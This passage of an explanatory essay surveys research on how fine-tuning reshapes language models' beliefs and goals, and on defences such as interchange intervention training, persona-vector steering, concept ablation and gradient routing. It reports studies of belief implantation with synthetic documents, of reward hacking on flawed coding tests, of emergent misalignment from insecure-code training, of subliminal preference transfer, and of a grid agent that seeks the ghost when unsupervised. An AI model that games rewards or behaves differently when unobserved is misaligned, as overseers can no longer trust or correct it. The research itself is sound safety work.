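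For each of 5,000 test cases, Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the network on one new sentence and gave the Bayesian model the same sentence as strong evidence. The table covers the cases in which the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation, should have changed. It gives the share of answers on which the network agreed with the Bayesian model:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
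|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| A dependent fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edit made the change specified in the sentence and left other subjects unchanged, but it almost never carried over to facts that depended on that change, and often not even to a rewording of the sentence. In one case, the network learned that a writer had studied at a new university but gave a low probability to the same sentence with "is true" added.

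The most likely cause is that the map was wrong before training. The Bayesian model predicted the network's answers well, but a network that had memorised every occupation separately would give the same answers without linking schools to occupations. The network's probabilities for logically related sentences were also inconsistent before any edit. Hase and colleagues didn't run an interchange intervention, which could have tested the map by copying the activations for one person's school into a sentence about another person and checking whether the predicted occupation changed to match.

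The data may be partly responsible, since one sentence about a school describes little of what should change. Hase and colleagues point out that learning to predict a fixed body of text doesn't teach a network to revise its beliefs. Sometimes the correct update isn't defined. If a network learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian. Hase and colleagues also note that a larger network might have done better.

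### Beliefs implanted with documents

Later work used far more training data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote news articles, textbooks and other documents set in a world where the fact is true. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model on the mixture, a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*.

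One of the 24 implanted facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether it affected related beliefs, the researchers asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models mostly answered as if the implanted facts were true, even after a warning that their training had included something false or after four turns of debate with another model. A persuasive system prompt also affected related answers, but its effect often disappeared when the model was challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly, did poorly on both kinds of test.

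This success fits the idea that single-sentence edits fail partly because the training data specify too little of the intended change. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents generalized better than training on paraphrases of a single description. But the documents could also discuss a fact's implications, so the model may have learned some conclusions directly from them instead of inferring them. The standard was also looser than in the Wikidata experiment, because graders judged only whether an answer fit the false fact better than the true one, not whether each related belief had changed by the right amount.

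Facts that contradict basic science were harder to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A high-level model with one variable for this belief can't account for both answers, so there may be no model of the chosen kind that fits.

The probes also gave conflicting results. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true. Probes trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths detected most of the falsehoods, except the most plausible ones. A developer could therefore conclude that the upgrade had succeeded or failed, depending on which probe they used. Slocum and colleagues add that a detectable difference need not mean the model disbelieves the claims, since a probe may pick up traces of how the documents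 were written.

### A belief that doesn't guide later training

An implanted belief should also affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways, but a prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent that wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether an implanted belief could do the same.

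They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix flaws. The model then passed the belief tests. It described reward hacking favorably, continued to do so in debates, and approved more of the reward-hacking answers it would later train on. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

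Misalignment scores were higher in the four runs with the documents (0.37 to 0.55) than in the five runs without them (0.25 to 0.36), although a goal model that recorded the new belief would predict little broader harm. Putting the same idea in the training prompt kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny suggest that an older association between cheating and bad character persisted despite the new belief. To test this, they implanted an association the model didn't already have, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model did judge actions this way more often.

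This is good evidence for an omitted variable. The strength of the old association hardly showed in the belief tests but affected what training did, much like the imbalance between the weights in the two-weight network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the documents had already raised misalignment on one test before the reinforcement learning began. The belief tests may also have been a poor measure of what the model had learned. Jose and Stastny used one model and one training environment, and caution that more documents, or better ones, might work.

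### One training run, two descriptions

Nobody can calculate the correct upgrade for preferences, and the same training data may support several. The best-known example is the 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues that introduced emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports such answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

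Betley and colleagues also trained models on examples in which the user requested insecure code for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither these models nor those trained on secure code became broadly misaligned.

A developer could describe the original training as "write insecure code" or as "be the kind of author who would write insecure code". The first upgrade changes one preference. The second changes a variable, Author, on which the value of every reply depends. They make different predictions:

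| Result | "Write insecure code" | "Be the kind of author who would" |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in new programs | Predicted | Predicted |
| Malicious answers on other subjects | Not predicted | Predicted |
| A difference between the original and classroom framings on other subjects | Not predicted | Predicted |

So the same training update does not match the first upgrade but may match the second. This supports the explanation that the data specified a different upgrade from the one the developer intended.

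*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each post-training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts out 99% confident that the Assistant is careful and 1% that it is malicious, and that a careful author writes unannounced insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. One example of such code multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises its probability from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. If a teacher asked for the insecure code, both kinds of author would be equally likely to supply it and the probability would stay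 at 1%, so identical code could have different effects.

Researchers proposed the Author upgrade to explain a known result, so it needs support from other experiments. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, while training it on good advice did not. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect in many cases. A reward is a single number, which can carry little information about a malicious character, so the character was probably in the model already.

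Wang and colleagues also looked for that character inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found features with similar effects in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. These shared features are consistent with the attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in three differently trained models.

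### Where the Author upgrade fails

If training simply made the Assistant malicious, a fine-tuned model should describe itself accordingly. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this with six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. They showed each one descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also recorded how many of 350 questions received at least one harmful answer in ten attempts:

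| Fine-tuned on | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three models behaved harmfully but identified as aligned. When the insecure-code model had to pick out its own answers, it recognised 97% of the least harmful ones and only 14% of the most harmful. Weckauff and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis, that harmful behaviour and self-assessment corresponded to nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. A goal model with one Author variable therefore needs at least one more variable for how the model describes itself.

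The direction for misalignment also varies with the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports similar directions in models trained on advice and on general chat, but very different ones in models trained on code. Removing a model's own direction reduced its misalignment, while removing the direction found in an insecure-code model with the same base model increased it. A developer who used the same map of "malicious author" for both kinds of training could therefore increase misalignment.

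Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Where it appeared, it came after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. The first part of a run could therefore be better described as learning to "write insecure code", and the whole run as learning to "be the kind of author who would write insecure code".

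Surface features of the data can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but mostly because of a difference in answer length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Without this control, a developer might have concluded that Author had changed back for good.

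Fine-tuning for ordinary purposes can also change a model's safety behavior, which developers usually intend to leave unchanged. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, compared 213 fine-tuned models from a public website with their originals on 1,523 safety prompts. They measured the mismatch in each of 13 categories as the difference between the average harm scores. They then trained small add-on modules that make a model describe its own shifts, and these also worked on models and categories that weren't in their training data. Such a description could alert a developer to a mismatch, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

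### The persona subspace

Mohammed Suhail Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* comes closest to connecting a weight update with a high-level variable. It examines whether the Author variable exists before fine-tuning and whether training works through it.

To find the variable, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice on the same response, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf did this in four subjects and kept four directions for each. The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

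Nadaf also tested whether the first gradient step already leads towards misalignment. For each test question, let M be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

M(θ + Δθ) ≈ M(θ) + ∇M(θ) · Δθ

The last term forecasts how much a training step will change M, without running the step. Nadaf computed it for 75 groups of questions. In 69% of them, the first step on insecure code led further towards misalignment than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. The forecasts also correlated with the actual changes in M over the next 375 steps (r between 0.77 and 0.80).

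The correlation is less informative than it looks, because it mostly reflects that any fine-tuning shifts some questions more easily than others. The educational training also raised M on average, and the difference between the two framings was only about 7% of the effect they shared. This contrast is the best support for the Author upgrade, but in this model it appears in the gradients and not in behaviour. A judge rated 1.8 to 5.2% of the model's answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version.

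Interventions on the subspace had much larger effects. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice prevented misalignment, as an earlier section mentioned, but removing it from the gradients did not:

| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No removal | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% |
| No removal, in the gradient experiment | 26.7% |
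| Subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.6% |

Adding the subspace to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers, while adding a random vector of the same size caused none.

The two kinds of removal may have had such different effects because weights can influence a variable indirectly. Suppose the persona is a single activation, p, in a late layer. Removing p from the gradients prevents training from writing to p directly, but training can still raise another activation, q, in an earlier layer, and existing weights may turn q into p. This fits Nadaf's measurements, in which the persona directions made up only 0.3% of the total weight change in already misaligned models. The comparison isn't exact, because the gradient experiment trained fewer kinds of weights.

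A developer can't tell from a good state map which weight changes will alter the variable it reads, so blocking the obvious ones may have no effect.

The removal experiment supports the view that training on bad advice changes a general Author variable and not only the advice the model gives. Its main weakness is that the removal also eliminated the behaviour the training was meant to teach, lowering the score for bad advice in the trained subject from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the removal prevented misalignment in particular or left the model unable to play any bad character. The result was the same after Nadaf separated the subspace from the direction for the model's usual assistant behaviour, so the removal didn't work merely by disturbing that behaviour.

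Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by only 36%, so the subspace doesn't fully account for misalignment once training is over. All these results come from one model, and Nadaf doesn't know whether the model's original training or its post-training created the subspace.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on lists of numbers can change its preferences, which a developer would not expect. They called this effect *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats" and continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model then trains on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

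Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions.

A short calculation gives the idea. Let both start at θ₀, and let the teacher's weights change by a small amount Δ as it acquires a preference. On any set of inputs, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with half the squared error as the loss, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of the two changes is

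Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So whatever the inputs are about, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's outputs on those inputs didn't change. If the teacher acquired its preference through a small gradient step, moving in that direction strengthens the preference in the student too.

The shared start matters because it determines which behaviours depend on the same weights. For example, a linear network could have a constant input of 1, two hidden neurons, and two outputs, one for numbers and one for a preference. In the first version, one hidden neuron feeds both outputs and the other is unused. In the second version, each output has its own hidden neuron. Connections in use have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, so both versions give 1 for both the number and the preference.

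A teacher copied from the first version takes a step that adds 0.1 to each weight that produces its preference. Its preference rises to 1.21, and the number it outputs rises to 1.1 because the two share a neuron. Both versions then train for one step to output 1.1, with a learning rate of 0.3. The preference rises to 1.03 in the first version and stays at 1 in the second. No update rule that depends only on the old preference and the training data could predict both results, so the goal model is missing a variable for how the preference shares weights with other behaviour.

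Experiments on language models point the same way. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang and colleagues did find some, but it was much weaker. They trained many students from the Pythia-160M family on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than every comparison student, and the typical size of the increase among them:

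| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every comparison | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start therefore makes a large difference but isn't necessary, contrary to the argument of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by changing all the weights, so it doesn't depend on fine-tuning through a small set of added weights, despite what the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests.

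Of the experiments on language models, these comparisons are the closest to the fibre test, which trains networks with the same goal model on the same data. They don't qualify as that test because nobody checked that the students had the same preferences before training.

The strength of a teacher's preference for bears alone doesn't determine how much of it a student picks up either. In another experiment, students learned from the probabilities that teachers gave to each next word. The teachers had acquired their preference from documents that stated it at either the beginning or the end. Both kinds of teacher were about equally biased, but those whose documents stated the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it.

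The numbers themselves are more informative than they look. Tang and colleagues replaced each teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. This kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in four OLMo models. The data therefore contained more than the instruction to "continue this sequence", but in a form that no reader would notice.

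What the student acquires is also uncertain. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to name related traits as well as the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when a teacher loves owls, a student that names owls more often may have acquired the preference or only a stronger tendency to mention owls. A teacher that disliked owls would distinguish these possibilities, because a student that had acquired its preference would choose owls less often, while one that had acquired only the tendency would still mention them more.

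## Training a network to fit the high-level model

A developer can make the intended goal model part of the training instead of hoping that the network ends up with it. The loss then penalises the network both for wrong answers and for departing from the goal model. If this works completely, the two routes agree by construction, because the developer upgraded the goal model first and then trained the network until it fit.

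### Training on swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which uses interchange interventions as training examples. The researcher first decides which neurons should hold each variable of the high-level model. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, but give the chosen neurons their activations from a source input.
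2. Make the matching swap in the high-level model and take its output as the correct answer.
3. Measure how far the network's output is from that answer, and change the network's weights to reduce the difference.

DAS uses the same comparison but freezes the weights and learns where the variable is. IIT fixes the place and changes the weights.

Geiger and colleagues' smallest example is a network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1:

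h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive output means "true", and the network is right on all four inputs. The high-level model has one variable for each input, and the researcher aligns these variables with h₁ and h₂. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the researcher replaces the base's h₁ with the source's. The high-level model then has 1 for both variables, so it gives "true". The network gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. One gradient step on this swap raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly adjusts the output weights and the constant. All 32 swaps then succeed, and the answers on ordinary inputs stay the same.

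Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers train on a sample of pairs. A larger experiment shows how much the choice of swaps matters. Each input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training images never had certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1 in the top right, but the test images did.

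| Training | Correct answers on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The successful version of IIT also moved activations between positions, for example from the top right of the source to the bottom left of the base. Without those swaps, the network reached an IIA of 99.5% on the training images but failed on new images. A developer who trains a network to fit a goal model using swaps between medical prompts therefore can't assume that the network also fits it on legal prompts.

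Extra images worked almost as well as IIT here, but a network can answer correctly without having the right structure. When Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge how two sentences are related, training on extra examples produced perfect accuracy but very low IIA. IIT brought both close to 100%.

Researchers have since adapted the method. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to build a causal graph into networks that predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) instead freeze a classifier and train a second system to explain its decisions. The second system includes a copy of the classifier's final layers, which is trained to respond to swaps as the original does. Each step swaps a random 20% of the neurons.

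*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version of this training for features that should not affect the output. It adds a penalty if the output changes when the network receives activations from an input that differs only in such a feature. A developer could use this to reduce sycophancy by swapping in activations from a prompt that asks the same question but states a different user opinion, and penalising any change in the answer.

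That version requires only a list of irrelevant features, but full IIT requires a complete high-level model, which the researcher has to supply, as Tomaszewski (2026) notes in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*. The right model is obvious for digits, but for an assistant the developer would have to specify the correct choice after every swap of Truth or Approval. IIT would also impose a bad goal model, such as one that merges the two kinds of sycophancy, as readily as a good one.

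### Steering during fine-tuning

Other methods need only a direction in the activations that represents one trait. A *persona vector* is the average activation over replies that show the trait, minus the average over replies that show its opposite. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and used them to predict from training data which traits fine-tuning would shift, and to prevent those shifts.

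To prevent it, the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the trait is a single activation, p, which starts at 0, and the training data call for p = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for p is p − 1, so training raises p to 1. If the developer adds ε to p, the gradient becomes p + ε − 1. With ε = 1, the gradient is zero from the start, so p stays at 0. With ε = 2, training lowers p to −1, leaving the network with less of the trait than it started with.

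Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found much the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. The training signal switched from raising the trait to lowering it as the added vector's strength rose from 0.5 to 0.75. At a strength of 2, the trained network's activations were less "evil" than the original's. Its answers scored 33.3 out of 100 for evil, compared with 91.7 without the vector. On milder training data, the score fell from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same size gave almost no protection.

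The malicious answers were rewritten in capital letters to test whether the defence would also block a harmless habit. The unprotected model used capitals 99.4% of the time, but the protected one only 50.8%. Stronger steering almost eliminated the malice but also blocked the capitals. The method reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

The traits were not independent either. Adding the evil vector while training on sycophantic data lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. Grant and colleagues had predicted this difference from gradients before any fine-tuning. A goal model with unconnected variables for evil and sycophancy would not have captured this difference.

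Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that steering with an evil vector reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6% over four kinds of harmful training data. Steering also made models learn less of what the data directly taught. For example, after training on bad legal advice, 3.9% of answers to legal questions were harmful with steering, compared with 22.7% without it. Steering interfered more with reinforcement learning. Training normally raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%, but accuracy ended at 66.0% with weak steering and 38.3% with strong steering.

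Kaczér and colleagues tested a simpler defence that worked nearly as well. They mixed 5% ordinary examples into the training data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3% without weakening the narrow behaviour, so a developer may be able to protect a goal without finding its direction.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

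*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) removes a direction from the activations throughout training instead of adding to it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Here v is the direction, with length 1. The developer removes the concept during training, so the network has to fit the data without it, and stops removing it afterward. Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace was this kind of intervention.

Removing a direction only from the gradients is much less effective. When Grant and colleagues did this at every layer, the evil score after a short training run was 89.6, compared with 90.0 normally. Nadaf's gradient experiment had also failed, possibly because training can still strengthen the weights that read the trait. If the output is r·p, blocking the gradient for p still leaves a gradient for r, equal to the error times p. Removing p from the activations makes both gradients zero.

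Schreiber and Goldstein report that CAFT balances learning the task and avoiding misalignment better than stopping training early does, but it requires interpretability work on each model. Early stopping is still a strong alternative because, on average, 93% of the learning came before the misalignment. In five of seven cases, stopping in time avoided misalignment completely while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

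### Correcting the reward

A developer can also remove an unwanted concept from the reward. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exponential formula for preference upgrades and treats the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts. Suppose people like pleasing replies, so their ratings equal truth + 0.5 × approval. If the developer subtracts 0.5 × approval, the upgrade rewards only truth. The approval score can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature.

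Bhalla and colleagues compared the features of preferred and rejected replies in Dolci, an open post-training dataset, to find out which concepts it rewards. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. The comparison explained 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed during training, and 58% when the researchers made separate predictions for particular kinds of prompt. They also found that some examples rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model became less safe after training.

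A developer could use such a comparison to discover before training that the data specify a different upgrade from the intended one. But the prompts in this test came from Dolci itself, so the accuracy may be lower on other prompts.

### Confining a goal to chosen weights

Persona vectors and CAFT act on activations, while gradient routing controls which weights learn from which examples. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. Where the mask is 0, that example causes no learning.

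They used this to separate two goals. An agent in a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond and a ghost was supposed to go to the diamond. The supervisor could see which of the two the agent had reached in some episodes but not others, and the agent could tell which squares were supervised. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when supervised and to go to the ghost if it was nearby when unsupervised.

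The routed network had a module for each goal. When the supervisor saw the agent reach the diamond, training updated only the diamond module, and when it saw the agent reach the ghost, training updated only the ghost module. In unsupervised episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues used the diamond module without the ghost module. With 5% supervision, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much.

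This design settles part of the model map before training, since the developer knows which weights should serve each goal. Switching off a module's weights then changes the agent's goals in a predictable way. Cloud and colleagues caution that the remaining network must behave coherently on its own, which it won't always do.

In language models, researchers have mostly used routing to confine knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of routing to train a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. They confined knowledge of biology to chosen weights, then set those weights to zero. The model lost much of its knowledge of biology, and training on everything else was 6% slower.

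### Solving for the training data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start with a desired internal change and calculate which training data should produce it. They first measure how each internal quantity responds when a given kind of example receives slightly more weight in training. If χ is the table of these responses, a small change dh in the weights of the examples causes the internal change

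dμ = χ dh

For a target dμ, they choose

dh = χ†dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. This gives the smallest change in the data that comes as close as possible to the target.

Suppose that adding one unit of honesty examples raises the importance of truth by 0.3 and that of approval by 0.1, while adding one unit of kindness examples raises only approval, by 0.2. To raise truth by 0.3 and leave approval unchanged, the developer could add one unit of honesty examples and remove half a unit of kindness examples. But if each kind of example raised truth and approval equally, no mixture could raise truth alone.

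Wang and Murfet's own quantities, which were less like goals, measured how freely the weights in part of the network can vary before the loss rises. In a 3-million-parameter language model, the researchers targeted the *induction circuit*, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Giving the relevant words no weight in training almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Giving them four times the normal weight made it form sooner, often with three of its main attention heads instead of one or two.

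Another experiment was closer to the developer's problem. Networks learned to recognise correctly nested brackets from data that also fit a simpler rule, which only counts whether there are equally many opening and closing brackets. Sequences such as "))((", on which the two rules disagree, appeared only in the test. Wang and Murfet calculated which kinds of training example would favour each rule, then trained 100 networks on each dataset:

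| Training data | Average accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With examples chosen to favour counting | 0.4% |
| With examples chosen to favour nesting | 49.7% |

Both rules gave the same answer on every added example, but adding the examples still changed which rule the networks tended to learn. A developer with ambiguous training pairs like those of Ma and colleagues might therefore be able to favour truth over repetition, even without examples where the two differ.

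However, the method didn't always work as planned. The examples meant to favour nesting should have made the counting solution more constrained, but they mainly made the nesting solution less constrained. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for the formula, which is exact only for tiny changes. They also note that measuring the responses takes a lot of computation, even in small models.

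### What happens in the next training run

A network can fit the goal model perfectly and then stop fitting it when training continues. The balanced and unbalanced versions of the two-weight network respond identically to every swap between inputs, so they have the same IIT loss, even though their goal models differ after the next gradient step. IIT can bring a network into the right fibre, but it can't identify which weights there will follow the next upgrade.

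Experiments on other constraints show that later training can undo them, some more easily than others. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty prevented emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, but the misalignment appeared after a little more training without the penalty. The model without biology was more resistant. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore its knowledge, compared with 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology after training. The removal was as durable as leaving biology and related subjects out of the training data.

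A developer could keep the IIT loss in every later training run, though anyone else who fine-tuned the model would have to do the same. A more direct approach would be to simulate the next update and add the commutation error, the difference between the two routes, to the loss. In the two-weight network, it would be enough to penalise the imbalance between the weights, provided both were positive. There is no known equivalent for language models, and simulating updates throughout training would take a lot of compute.
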